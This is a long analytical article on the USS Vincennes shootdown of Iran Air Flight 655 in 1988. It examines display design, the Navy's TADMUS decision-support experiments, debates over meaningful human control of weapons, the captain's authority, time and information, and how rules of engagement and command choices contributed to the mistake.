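*Peril for Pilots* (Squires, 1988), a newspaper report, quotes three of the witnesses, including Richard Pew, who managed a psychology department at the research company BBN. Pew said that automation could make people rely too much on a computer's advice. The report also described the opposite danger, that people overwhelmed by information ignore much of it. Pew said that switching between unfinished tasks put "heavy demands on memory". This is directly relevant to the Vincennes, where the read-out left operators to remember earlier altitudes.

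Richard Nisbett of the University of Michigan said that people under stress may treat other people's judgments as fact. The force anti-air warfare coordinator gave a very similar explanation for why he believed the reports of a descent. Robert Helmreich of the University of Texas thought that more training in stressful conditions might have led the crew to stop and examine "the links in the chain". He said he meant double-checking what was happening, not rereading the manual.

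The psychologists had relied on the Fogarty report and the reviewing officers' comments, so their testimony added no new evidence about what happened on the ship. It shows that the crew's mistakes were of a familiar kind. Squires's account does not mention them blaming any particular screen or control, and their remedies included training and procedures as well as caution about adding automation.

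### Why some operators read the displays correctly

Many people used the displays successfully, and anyone who blames the displays has to explain why. The men who broadcast the radio warnings read out accurate altitudes. The officer at the air-warfare console remembered that at one point the aircraft was at about 9,000 feet and flying at 360 to 380 knots, which matches the tapes. Another officer noticed that the aircraft was climbing and suggested that it was commercial, and the captain of the Sides correctly judged that it was no threat.

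These successes show that the displays did not make a mistake inevitable, but the design may still have contributed, because a feature can make an error more common even when most people avoid it. The broadcasters also had an easier job, since they had to read one current number, while deciding whether an aircraft was climbing meant comparing several.

The correct altitude readings came from earlier in the approach. No witness in the published findings clearly remembered a correct altitude after the aircraft came within 15 miles, which is when the false reports began to reach Rogers. The early readings may therefore be weak evidence of how well people could use the consoles in the last half-minute.

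But the tactical information coordinator had managed well enough with the same read-out until the aircraft was 15 miles away. By then, less time was left and alarm in the room was growing. This suggests that the display alone did not cause the false report of a descent. At most, it was a weakness that did harm once the crew were under severe pressure.

### The TADMUS experiments

The Navy responded to the shootdown with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which studied both training and displays. It is the closest thing to a test of whether better displays would have helped.

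*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that experienced officers using existing displays in simulated missions made errors closely resembling those suspected on the Vincennes. Teams confused track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033. They remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, or the reverse, and attached past events to the wrong track. Some kept their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned later. These tests make the theories about the Vincennes more believable, although they can't show which error occurred there.

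The researchers then built a decision-support system, which is software that informs or advises a human decision-maker. They wanted it to present existing data more clearly and leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers. One display plotted an aircraft's altitude and range over time, so that officers didn't have to remember its earlier movements. Another listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a track, along with the assumptions behind it. The refined version also had an arrow showing whether altitude was rising, steady or falling, and small read-outs for the most important tracks.

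Eight expert teams, each built around a ship's captain and tactical action officer, tested an earlier version in a simulator. Each team ran four scenarios, two with only its usual displays and two with the new system added. The researchers varied the order to reduce the effects of practice. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many aircraft and ships, little time and several ambiguous contacts.

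With the new system, teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts at the early and middle stages of a scenario. The difference was not significant by the late stage, perhaps because the threats had become obvious. Teams were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats. They gave warnings and trained fire-control radars on targets about as often as before.

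The teams also talked less and exchanged less basic sensor data by voice, presumably because they could see it for themselves. About a fifth of all their communications tried to clear up uncertainty. With the new system, a smaller share of these concerned speed and altitude, electronic signals such as IFF, or the identity of tracks. Questions about where a track was on the map were as common as before, and the tested version was not linked to the map. The displays themselves probably helped, since the improvement appeared mainly where the system supplied the missing information. This is relevant to the Vincennes, whose officers learned the aircraft's altitude by voice.

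The experiment does not show that a better display would have saved Flight 655. The results published by Morrison and colleagues do not include a count of neutral aircraft that teams shot at by mistake. Recognising threats sooner and defending against them in time is valuable, but Rogers defended his ship against an aircraft that was not a threat. The officers rated the list of evidence highly as a way to avoid attacking friendly or neutral aircraft, which is encouraging but is only their opinion.

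The researchers lacked the resources to test the displays separately, so it is unknown how much of the benefit came from the altitude history. They also tested only eight teams, in a simulator. The system produced its own threat assessments, so a crew might trust a wrong one, a risk that Aegis had not posed on 3 July. The published results do not show how teams behaved when an assessment was wrong.

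Better displays were only part of the programme. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith set out plans for its last phase, to study how to combine decision support with training.

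## Whether the captain was only a nominal check

A better display can help only someone who has time to read it and the power to act on it. Some writers doubt that air defence operators still have either. They see the operator as a nominal check, who must approve the system's actions but lacks the time, information or independence to catch its errors. Captain Rogers is hard to fit into this view because he had far more power over the launch than the operators these writers usually have in mind, and he still did not catch the mistake.

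### What "meaningful human control" means

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, in the debate about weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts 2021), a study of air defence systems, explains that the group wanted to open a discussion about what human control should involve. As a minimum, the group insisted that a machine should never use force with no human control at all, and that someone "simply pressing a 'fire' button" because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, is not controlling the weapon. Article 36 later added that control depends on predictable technology, accurate information for the user, the chance to intervene in time, and accountability afterwards.

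Michael Horowitz, who helped run the survey experiments on identifying aircraft, and Paul Scharre gave a more practical account in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They argued that operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge whether the attack is lawful. Designers must also have tested the weapon, and operators must have trained on it, well enough to ensure effective control. Horowitz and Scharre warned against holding new weapons to a standard that ordinary ones have never met, since soldiers have always fired on imperfect information.

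*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for such control, both of which an automatic weapon could meet without a person at the controls. "Tracking" means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. "Tracing" means that one can trace the system's actions to at least one person who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible. A weapon that somebody fires by hand could still fail these conditions.

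Tracing is easy in the Vincennes case because Rogers made the decision to fire. Tracking is harder to assess. If the "system" is the ship's crew and computers together, it did not respond to the facts that mattered. The ship fired even though Aegis held data that counted against an attack and everyone aboard presumably wanted to avoid killing airline passengers. But tracking is a general capacity to respond to reasons, and a system with that capacity can still fail on one occasion.

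The US government prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" to "meaningful human control". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes the 2012 US policy that requires such judgment. American delegates to the UN talks gave the example of an operator "reflexively pressing a button" to approve whatever a weapon recommends. Such an operator might control every part of the weapon and still exercise almost no judgment.

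In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) calls the term "meaningful human control" contentious, partly because "meaningful" is subjective. Devitt quotes an older and plainer test from the philosopher Peter Asaro, who wrote that a person who verifies targets and starts an attack needs enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable for the result.

Most of these accounts depend on whether the person had the authority, enough time, and good enough information to decide. The Vincennes case also raises the question of whether the captain's sources were independent of one another, because several people repeating the same mistake can sound like confirmation.

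### The argument that operators have a minimal role

Bode and Watts argue that people have already lost meaningful control over some air defence decisions, although no government openly chose to give it up. Their argument has six steps:

1. Control over an attack is meaningful only if operators understand how the system chooses targets, understand the situation, and can question the system's conclusions.
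2. Since the 1970s, designers have automated more and more of the work, mostly in small steps, because missiles and aircraft became too fast for people to handle unaided.
3. This has turned operators from active controllers into supervisors, who lose touch with the situation and may not know how the machine reaches its conclusions.
4. Supervisors must still notice when the machine is wrong and step in, often within seconds, and people cannot do this reliably.
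5. In some decisions to attack, human control has therefore become meaningless, even though a human is present.
6. Because governments go on using such systems, the reduced role has come to seem acceptable, which undermines attempts to write a stronger standard into law.

Bode and Watts support this with a catalogue of 28 air defence systems and a study of five shootdowns, including Flight 655 and the two by Patriot in 2003. The catalogue is good evidence for the second step. In automatic mode, several of the guns and missiles that protect ships at close range can reportedly go from detecting a target to engaging it in about six seconds, which is too short for anyone to deliberate much. The third and fourth steps rest mainly on Patriot, which they examine in the most detail. The sixth is the hardest to test, because it concerns an unspoken norm and governments publish little about how they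 use these weapons.

Flight 655 fits the argument poorly. Bode and Watts attribute the shootdown to the complexity of people and machines working together. They say the crew did not understand the situation well, and they cite press reports that several senior men were uncomfortable with their computerised roles. They also suggest that the changed track number led to the false altitude, although there is little evidence for that. In their view, officials who blame "human error" after such accidents draw attention away from the technology. That warning is fair in general, but the reviewers of this case did not mainly blame the crew. Crowe held Iran principally responsible and found no culpable conduct aboard the ship.

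A job can also be complex without being minimal. Bode and Watts rank human control on five levels, which they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. From most control to least, people deliberate about a specific target before attacking it, choose from a program's list of targets, approve a target the program has selected, have only a short time to veto the program's target, or have no say before the program attacks. Bode and Watts put air defence decisions in general near the low end. They do not place the Vincennes on the scale, but it belongs at or near the top, because Aegis neither selected the airliner as a target nor recommended an attack.

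They also make two factual errors. They write that the decision to fire came four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar, but the ship's tapes show it came after seven. At four minutes, the ship had only announced that it intended to fire at 20 miles. They later write that the system correctly showed the airliner descending, though they had said earlier that it showed a climb. Neither error undermines the argument, but the first makes Rogers's decision look more rushed than it was.

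### Authority

Rogers had real power to refuse. His standing orders of January 1988 allowed only the captain and the tactical action officer to release weapons, according to the US Department of Defense report. The orders specifically withheld that power from the force anti-air warfare coordinator, who could only recommend a shot.

Rogers used that power when he held fire at 20 miles, although the coordinator had asked to engage there and the admiral had agreed. He refused only once and reversed the decision little more than a minute later, but the refusal shows that he did not simply approve what his adviser proposed.

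Crist also wrote that Rogers practised "command by negation", in which subordinates act on their own judgment unless the commander overrules them. In much of the ship's business, his role was therefore closer to a veto than to active control. Firing a missile, however, required him to turn a key.

Even that did not launch a missile, because the officer at the air-warfare console was still struggling to select a weapon. In a recording of the ship's last warning on the military frequency, someone in the background says "hit Standard missile", the name of the weapon, apparently to coach him. The missile system supervisor then had to authorise the shot. People had to act deliberately at every stage of the launch, unlike the Patriot launch in 2003 that nobody had decided to make.

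The Vincennes did carry a weapon closer to the kind that worries Bode and Watts. Its two Phalanx guns, a last defence against missiles, could find and fire at targets automatically. On 3 July one was out of order, and the other was in automatic mode, but the crew had set it to "hold fire" and it played no part in the shootdown.

The extra steps in the missile launch gave people more chances to stop it but little reason to do so. The supervisor's request for spoken confirmation checked only whether the crew meant to fire. In the 17 seconds between the turn of the key and the launch, nobody is recorded as asking again whether the aircraft was a fighter.

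### Time

Even by the shortest estimate, Fogarty's, Rogers knew about a possible threat for more than three and a half minutes. That is not long, but operators of some other systems get much less time. According to Bode and Watts, the crew of the Iranian battery that shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020 had about ten seconds to interpret their data, less than a twentieth of the time Rogers had.

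The captain could not give all of that time to the aircraft. Besides fighting the boats, he had tactical command of the frigate Montgomery and, from about 0651Z, the Sides, and he was preparing to take control of American combat aircraft on their way to the area. Crist thought the captain regarded the boats as the most immediate danger.

Holding fire at 20 miles gave Rogers roughly another 80 seconds, judging by the aircraft's speed. But the tests he relied on in that time could hardly have cleared an airliner, because its pilot was probably not listening to the warnings and could not have detected a fire-control radar. Rogers hesitated because the aircraft was not emitting radar signals, but that could not show it was harmless, since Iran's Maverick missiles used television guidance and a pilot could launch one without radar.

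An innocent aircraft and an attacking one could have given the same results on all three tests. The altitude was more useful, and there was time to check it throughout the approach. So Rogers's problem was partly a shortage of time and partly that he and his adviser spent the time they had on other things.

It is also doubtful that automation caused the shortage of time. Bode and Watts argue generally that machines have become too fast for the people who supervise them, but Aegis usually gives its crew more time to judge aircraft because its long-range radar detects them sooner. Crowe pointed out that most of this advantage disappeared close to an airfield, and called the problem one of geography. The Vincennes detected Flight 655 over the runway, 47 miles away, and no radar could have found it earlier. A less automated ship in the same place would have had no more time, and probably less.

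The case is borderline by Asaro's standard, which requires enough time to deliberate. The captain of the Sides judged the same aircraft correctly in the same few minutes, but he was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying towards his ship. The time was probably enough for an officer who could concentrate on the aircraft, but perhaps not for Rogers.

### Information

Rogers had a great deal of information, but some of the most important items were false, and he had learned those from other people's reports rather than from a display.

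Crist's endorsement describes an officer who did not normally use his character read-out because the operators were better trained to read one. This was probably the force anti-air warfare coordinator. The description follows a remark about Rogers and can be mistaken for one of him, but censors blacked out the officer's name and left Rogers's name visible elsewhere in the endorsement. If the officer was the coordinator, the habit is worse than it would have been in Rogers, because the coordinator's job was to check the air picture for the captain.

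Crowe concluded that, given what was in Rogers's mind, there was "no other prudent or responsible course". But Crowe was judging blame, and a person can act reasonably on false information and still have poor control over the result, like a careful driver with a faulty speedometer. Even if Crowe was right, Rogers may have lacked meaningful control. Horowitz and Scharre's account requires that he have enough information to judge whether the attack was lawful. Rogers thought he did, and he had no good way to discover his mistake.

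The best chance to find out came at about 0651Z, two to three minutes before Rogers fired, when an officer who had watched the altitude rise called out "possible COMAIR" and Rogers raised a hand. The gesture shows that he heard the warning, but not what he thought of it. The published findings do not mention Rogers asking the officer for his reasons or telling anyone to check, or the officer repeating the warning. The officer had called out a tentative conclusion while others were confidently reporting an F-14. If he had called out "climbing through 9,000", Rogers would have had a fact that somebody could check against later reports. The warning may have contributed to Rogers's decision to hold fire about a minute later, but Crist mentioned only the missing radar emissions.

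The report does not name the officer. He may have been the combat information center officer, who had no console and worked at a table behind the coordinator, where he could see the coordinator's read-out. The large screens did not show altitude, so he must have read it from somebody's console. If it was the coordinator's, the coordinator had the airliner's track selected at 0651Z, with the correct altitude in front of him. That would help fill a gap left by the missing display data, although it would not show what the coordinator had selected when he reported the descent.

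The warning makes it hard to argue that the captain could only approve the launch. Someone aboard had reached a sensible conclusion and told the captain, who had the power to stop the launch, in time for him to do so. But the exchange went no further than one shouted phrase and a raised hand.

### Independence

A captain who cannot check the data himself can still be well protected against error if his sources make mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same mistake, their agreement may make him more certain without giving him better evidence.

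A simple calculation shows how much this matters. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that a report of a fighter is four times as likely to reach the captain if the aircraft really is a fighter as it is if the aircraft is an airliner. One such report favours "fighter" by 4 to 1. If three people reach that conclusion independently, from different evidence, their reports multiply:

4 × 4 × 4 = 64

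Three independent reports that each favour "fighter" by 4 to 1 together favour it by 64 to 1. But if one person makes the report and two others repeat it, the evidence stays at 4 to 1.

Whether the reports were independent can reverse the right conclusion. Suppose the captain began by thinking an airliner 16 times as likely as a fighter, and each independent report favored a fighter by 4 to 1. Three such reports should lead him to favor a fighter by 4 to 1, but one report heard three times should leave him favoring an airliner by 4 to 1. In practice, reports from people in the same room are usually neither fully independent nor purely repetition.

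On the Vincennes, the reports of an F-14 were closer to repetition than to independent confirmation. According to Crist, the force anti-air warfare coordinator took the reports of the identification supervisor and the tactical information coordinator together as confirming the identification. But the tactical information coordinator's own query had given him no new evidence of a fighter, so his report should have counted for little. When the force anti-air warfare coordinator told Rogers about an F-14, he was passing on much the same evidence.

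The supervisor's announcement may not have been the only source. If the disputed earlier report of F-14s was real and came from intercepted signals, it was partly independent.

Before the battle began, Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, which left a less experienced man at the air-warfare console. Crist thought that this "in effect denied a double check" on what the petty officers were reporting, but that Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen it.

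Many of Rogers's other grounds did not depend on his crew's judgment. The aircraft had taken off from an airfield that the military used, it was approaching, and it did not answer. These facts were true and separate, but most were weak evidence. An airliner leaving the same airport for Dubai would also have approached, and its pilot might well not have answered. A fact that is equally likely with an airliner or a fighter multiplies the odds in the calculation by 1, so a long list of such facts can feel persuasive without changing the odds.

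Rogers's control was therefore weakest in its independence. He was more than a nominal check, since he had the authority to decide, refused to fire at 20 miles and had several minutes to consider. He could reject his advisers' recommendations, but he couldn't check their facts well because he had little to compare them with. This weakness came from how information reached him, and it would have been much the same on a ship with a simpler computer if the captain had depended on the same few men.

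### A measure of human responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, try to put a number on how much a human contributes to what a combined human and machine system does. They distinguish a person's role responsibility, meaning the duties that come with the job, from causal responsibility, meaning the difference that the person's actions make. A captain always has full role responsibility for his ship. The measure concerns only the causal kind:

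Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome, such as firing or holding fire, and Y is everything the automated part of the system senses, infers and recommends. H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. H(Z) is how unpredictable the outcome is to begin with, and H(Z | Y) is how unpredictable it remains once Y is known. The ratio H(Z | Y)/H(Z) runs from 0, when Y fully determines the outcome, to 1, when Y gives no information about it.

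In another invented example, a commander fires in half of many engagements, so H(Z) is one bit. A system recommends firing half the time and holding the other half, and gives him no other information. If he follows its advice nine times in ten, whichever way it goes, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits and his score is about 0.47. If he always follows it, his score is 0, even though he presses the button himself. This is why Douer and Meyer call policies of keeping a human in the loop misleading. They found that the human share is often low even when people keep major functions.

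A system that informs without recommending usually leaves people a larger share. If the same commander saw only altitudes, speeds and codes, and someone who knew those data could predict his decision just six times in ten, his score would rise to about 0.97.

But a commander can still score low when the system makes no recommendation. If he knows only what the system shows him and applies a fixed rule to it, such as firing at anything that approaches below a certain height, the data determine his decision and he scores 0. Douer and Meyer ask what responsibility a person can have when all the information comes through a system he cannot check. In their model, a person must contribute something of his own, such as outside knowledge or a different way of weighing the data.

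Aegis made no recommendation, and the crew of the Vincennes also had intelligence warnings, a flight schedule and the lack of a reply on the radio to consider. They made mistakes of their own as well. Someone who had only the sensor data for Flight 655, which showed a steady climb and a civilian-type code, would have had trouble predicting that the ship would fire. The crew's own judgments and mistakes therefore probably contributed a great deal to the decision, which is further evidence against the idea that they merely approved a machine's choice.

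Nobody can calculate the actual figure, because the model describes averages over many events and assumes that the system's behaviour is stable and its probabilities are known, while the Vincennes fought one engagement. Douer and Meyer contrast their measure with an older one designed for single events, which gives a person a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for that person's action to decide the outcome. Rogers scores 1, the maximum, because there would have been no launch if he had not turned his key. The console officer and the missile system supervisor also score 1, because the launch needed them too. The older measure therefore shows that all three men mattered, but it cannot distinguish the captain who decided from the petty officer who carried out the order.

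Douer and Meyer's formula also treats the humans as a single unit, so it does not separate Rogers from his crew. One could instead count everything that reached him, from people as well as computers, as Y. His own share would then depend on how often he departed from what he was told. He did so at 20 miles but not at 12, and two decisions are far too few to give a rate.

A high score is not necessarily good either, because the formula counts any human influence that the machine's data cannot predict, including error. A captain who decided by tossing a coin would score 1. The false reports of a descent would also raise the crew's share, because they made the ship's behaviour depend less on what Aegis had recorded.

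## Orders, deployment and command as causes

Rogers had few ways to check his officers' reports, but the reports mattered so much partly because of choices people had made before Flight 655 took off. His superiors had decided what his crew would call an unidentified aircraft and how soon he could fire at one. Rogers had decided who would advise him and, to some extent, whether his ship would be in a gunfight. Accounts that focus on Aegis and its operators tend to omit these choices.

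### The order to assume an enemy

A task-group instruction of May 1988 required operators to label every track from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", according to the US Department of Defense report. An operator who followed it would have given that label to all ten civilian flights scheduled to leave Bandar Abbas on the day of the shootdown.

The label determined what the crew would assume without better evidence, though it did not authorize anyone to fire. Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to connect the aircraft with the gunboats "until proved otherwise", and that the proof never came. Under a neutral label, the crew would have treated the aircraft as unknown, rather than as an enemy, in the absence of proof.

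Crist wrote in his endorsement that he would have the instruction corrected. He put quotation marks around the word "all", which suggests he objected to its breadth. He also seems to have wanted to change the test for labelling an aircraft commercial, though censors removed the details. Crist did not write that the instruction had contributed to the shootdown. But if Crowe was right that Rogers had to treat an assumed enemy like an F-14, the instruction might have led to the same result without anyone misreading a transponder code.

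### Self-defence after the Stark

The rules of engagement were partly a response to the opposite mistake, failing to fire on an attacker. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi pilot attacked the American frigate Stark, believing it was Iranian or helping Iran. The attack killed 37 sailors (Los Angeles Times, 1987). American commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules, which Crowe summarised as meaning that captains did not have to wait to be shot at and had a clear duty to protect their ships. Standing orders for the Middle East force were blunter: "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

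Those orders also listed other measures to try if an aircraft ignored radio warnings, including fire-control radar, flares, searchlights and warning shots. Of these, the published chronology mentions only the radar, which the crew failed to assign in time. Visibility that morning was an estimated 8 to 10 miles, so the pilot might not have seen the other signals soon enough anyway.

A September 1986 supplement to the orders made it especially hard for an airliner to appear harmless. It described a suicide attack as the most serious threat and warned that the attacker would probably behave in a "normal" manner until the last moment. Fogarty reasoned similarly that a commander could not disregard an aircraft just because it flew in a commercial airway with a civilian-type code. Normal behaviour therefore did little to clear an airliner of suspicion, while any oddity, such as flying three miles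 from the centre line, still counted against it. Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement.

Recent experience also made an attack seem likely. In April 1988, in the same waters, the cruiser Wainwright had fired on an Iranian F-4 that ignored repeated warnings and kept approaching. Between 2 June and 2 July, the task force challenged aircraft 150 times, including Iranian military aircraft 125 times and airliners only twice. Crews would have learned to expect a fighter when they issued a challenge. The figures do not show that airliners were rare, because crews chose which aircraft to challenge.

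Even the 0647Z takeoff time was plausible for a fighter. Iranian F-14s had flown from Bandar Abbas on each of the previous eight days, and the intelligence summary listed the last two patrols as starting at 0700Z.

### Poor information about civil flights

The Navy gave its crews little information about civil traffic to weigh against these fears. In one week that July, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Omani control centre. Each American ship in the Gulf had only one VHF radio of the kind airliners use, and kept it on the international distress frequency. Changing the radio's preset frequencies could take an hour or more, so crews could not easily listen to the air traffic controllers, whose exchanges with the pilot would probably have identified Flight 655.

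The flight schedule aboard the Vincennes came from the first list of flight schedules the task force had sent to its ships, and it was five days old. The task force already knew that its warnings could endanger airliners. When the frigate Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight on 8 June, the airliner turned as instructed and nearly collided with another civil aircraft. Controllers in Dubai protested, and the American embassy apologised.

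*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), by the Navy's chief historian, attributes the failure to find Flight 655 on the schedule partly to darkness in the combat information center and a difference in time zones. The time-zone explanation is puzzling. American accounts put the take-off at 09:47, using a clock half an hour behind Iran's, and the schedule gave 09:50 in Iranian time. A sailor who forgot to convert would have found a difference of only three minutes, while one who converted correctly would have found the flight 27 minutes late.

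The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, also investigated the shootdown. In its report to ICAO, the Navy admitted that only one warning was so clear that the pilot could not have thought it was meant for another aircraft, according to a case study published by the U.S. Naval Institute. That warning came from the Sides about 40 seconds before the launch. It seems to have quoted the airliner's own transponder code, while the Vincennes had described the airliner by course, speed and altitude. Even if the pilot heard the Sides's warning, he had little more than 20 seconds to respond before Rogers turned the key.

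The admission weakens one of Rogers's main grounds for firing, the aircraft's silence, but it does not entirely clear the Iranian side. After the Stark attack, the United States issued a notice telling aircraft in the region to monitor the distress frequencies. ICAO and the State Department said the notice had gone to Iran's government. Crowe called the airliner crew's failure to monitor and answer negligent, but a pilot who was listening could still have misunderstood most of the warnings.

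### The ship's mission and its watch team

Cox writes that Admiral Carlisle Trost, the head of the Navy, objected to sending the Vincennes to the Gulf, but the Secretary of Defense approved the orders. Crowe defended the decision by citing Iran's Silkworm missiles, which could hit a ship within seconds of launch from the coast. Aegis was the best American defence against them. This justified having the ship nearby but not using it against gunboats. Fogarty warned that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons could often react faster than its sensors could evaluate a target.

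The Vincennes left at short notice and missed two exercises that ships normally completed before joining the Middle East force. It trained in the Philippines, where the crew had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft among many others. But the crew separated friends from enemies mainly by encrypted Mode IV signals, which neither an Iranian airliner nor an Iranian fighter would send, so the exercise was poor practice for telling those two apart. Fogarty judged the ship's training adequate but recommended that future missile exercises include drones flying like airliners.

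On the way to the Gulf, Rogers decided to seat the force anti-air warfare coordinator beside him, because the Vincennes was going to coordinate air defence for the whole task force. The arrangement suited that wider role, and the crew had practised it in May. But Fogarty found that it took the job of coordinating the ship's own air defence away from the officer at the air-warfare console and left him "acting largely as a console operator".

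The coordinator's combined duties had left him less able to judge the aircraft for himself, so Fogarty recommended that whoever held the post should not also be the radio talker. The newly combined duties made the false report of a descent harder to catch, though they did not cause it.

### Rochlin and the failure of control

In *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes* (1990), Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, treats the shootdown as the failure of a large military system. He bases his argument on Martin Landau's distinction between control and management. Control is possible when people have correct information and a model that covers every situation they will meet. They compare events with the model and correct any deviation. In management, people accept that some uncertainty will remain and adjust as they go, like a baseball player drifting back under a fly ball.

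In Rochlin's view, the equipment and training of the Vincennes had prepared its crew to be in control, and they expected uncertainty only where an enemy had deliberately created it. An airliner flying into a gunfight did not fit that expectation, and they reacted within "the script they were already playing". Rochlin thought the crew of the Sides, which had simpler equipment, had been freer to try other explanations.

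Rochlin did not accept stress as an excuse, because every battle is stressful and a warship that fails under stress has failed as a weapon. He found the claim that Aegis had worked correctly just as unsatisfactory, since the ship had still shot down an airliner. The Navy's inquiry asked whether Rogers was justified given what he knew, but Rochlin thought it should have asked how that information came to be so wrong.

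That criticism of the inquiry is largely fair. Fogarty recorded the labelling order, the poor flight data and the reorganised watch, but most of his general opinions concern whether people had acted properly. Rochlin's argument about control has less support. He had watched crews on aircraft carriers, not on Aegis cruisers, and inferred much about the Vincennes from the investigation report. The paper also describes the captain as mainly deciding whether to activate a computer-run missile system, which leaves out most of what the crew did. The crew of a less automated ship, with the same orders and in the same gunfight, could have made the same mistake.

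The paper's comparison of the two disasters is more useful. The Stark's crew failed to treat a dangerous aircraft as a threat, while the Vincennes crew treated a harmless one as an attacker. Rules that make captains quicker to fire reduce the risk of the first mistake but increase the risk of the second, unless crews also get better information. Rochlin pointed out that designers of nuclear weapons had worked hard to prevent both mistaken launches and failures to fire, but planners had rarely weighed both errors together for conventional weapons.

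Dotterway also looked for causes in the organisation. Her thesis used three models to trace the sequence of events, the links between people, tasks and technology, and the flow of corrections through the system. Her main finding was that the crew failed to tell two aircraft apart because the ship had too little "negative feedback", a signal that corrects a system when it drifts, as a thermostat does. On the Vincennes, an officer could have provided this by checking each spoken altitude against a read-out and correcting any errors.

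Dotterway supported Rogers's theory about the reused track number and concluded that stress mattered less than Fogarty had thought. The conclusion about stress does not follow from her statistics, which do not measure it. But her point about feedback is sound even if nobody confused two aircraft, because nobody corrected the false reports of a descent before Rogers fired.

### The criticism of Rogers

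Commander David Carlson, captain of the Sides, put more of the responsibility on Rogers. In September 1989 he wrote in *Proceedings* that restraint was not the Vincennes' "long suit" and that other officers had nicknamed it "Robo Cruiser", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. Carlson suspected the crew wanted to prove what Aegis could do, though he called this a guess.

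His concern began with an incident on 2 June, which the U.S. Naval Institute case study describes. An Iranian frigate had stopped a merchant ship to search it, as international law allowed. Robert Hattan, whom Carlson was about to replace as captain of the Sides, thought the Vincennes was too close. When Rogers ordered the Sides to take position behind the Iranian ship, Hattan protested that this would inflame the situation. Headquarters agreed and told the Vincennes to back off. In his memoir, Rogers dated the incident to 14 June and presented himself as the cautious one. He later accepted that the date was wrong.

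Newsweek's cover story "Sea of Lies" (July 1992), by John Barry and Roger Charles, accused Rogers of being too eager for combat, starting the fight with the gunboats and following them into Iranian waters. It also accused the government of covering this up.

The fight began after an Iranian boat fired near the ship's helicopter. The helicopter had orders to stay at least four miles from the boats, but its pilot told investigators that he had flown within two or three. At 0639Z Rogers reported that the boats were closing on his ships and asked permission to fire, which he received at 0641Z. Crowe told Congress in 1992 that the boats had turned towards the Vincennes at "time 42", a minute later. If Crowe remembered the data correctly, the distance had probably been shrinking until then because the American ships were chasing the boats.

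The Navy's report describes the boats as more threatening. It states that they had earlier closed to about four miles, and that the captain of the frigate Montgomery saw two of them manoeuvre erratically and appear to approach. Rogers told investigators that he had been ready to break off until the boats turned towards him. He also feared a massed attack by fast boats with rockets and machine guns. Fogarty concluded that Rogers had applied the rules of engagement correctly.

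Rogers later told reporters that he steamed north to bring the helicopter back under the protection of his missiles, and because the ship lost radio contact with it beyond 15 miles. But according to the case study, the helicopter could fly three times as fast as the ship and was already within range of those missiles. The destroyer squadron's commander had ordered the Vincennes north earlier that morning, so Rogers was not acting entirely on his own initiative. Cox, however, writes that Rogers had moved 50 miles off his station and that the squadron's commander had countermanded the move before the helicopter came under fire.

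The official defence of Rogers mostly concerned the decision to shoot at the aircraft. At an August 1988 news conference, Crowe said the crew's mistakes did not decisively change the picture "even cumulatively", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. In 1992 he angrily denied approving a cover-up. TIME's *Sailing The Sea of Lies* reported that he had already rebutted a claim about the seizure of several Iranian vessels in a secret war. That claim had little to do with Flight 655, so rebutting it did not answer the criticism of the gunfight.

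Cox now accepts much of that criticism. He writes that Rogers handled his ship aggressively and entered Iranian waters against standing orders, and that Admiral Less did not know this when he approved the attack. The rules allowed a ship to pursue an attacker that remained an imminent threat, but the boats may not have met that test. Crowe had said the Vincennes was in international waters, and later admitted this was wrong. These facts support a charge that officials withheld or misstated something important, but they do not show that the Navy invented its account of the aircraft, which rests on the ship's tapes.

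In defending Rogers, Crowe listed the gunfight first among the problems the captain could not control, but Rogers had some control over it. The fight took his attention, made a coordinated attack seem plausible and put the ship within a mile of the airway's centre line, almost underneath the airliner's path. Without it, he would probably have had more doubt about the aircraft and more freedom to act on that doubt. Still, he held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, which a captain looking for any excuse to shoot it down would not have done.

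### What the Sides comparison can show

The Sides is the nearest thing to a control case, because its crew followed the same aircraft without Aegis. Rochlin wrote that the ship was in "precisely the same circumstances" and that its crew accepted the aircraft as a civil airliner. Cox also writes that Carlson judged it to be one. But by Carlson's own account, he thought he was watching an F-14 and judged it "not a threat". At almost the moment the Vincennes fired its missiles, his specialists worked out that the aircraft was commercial.

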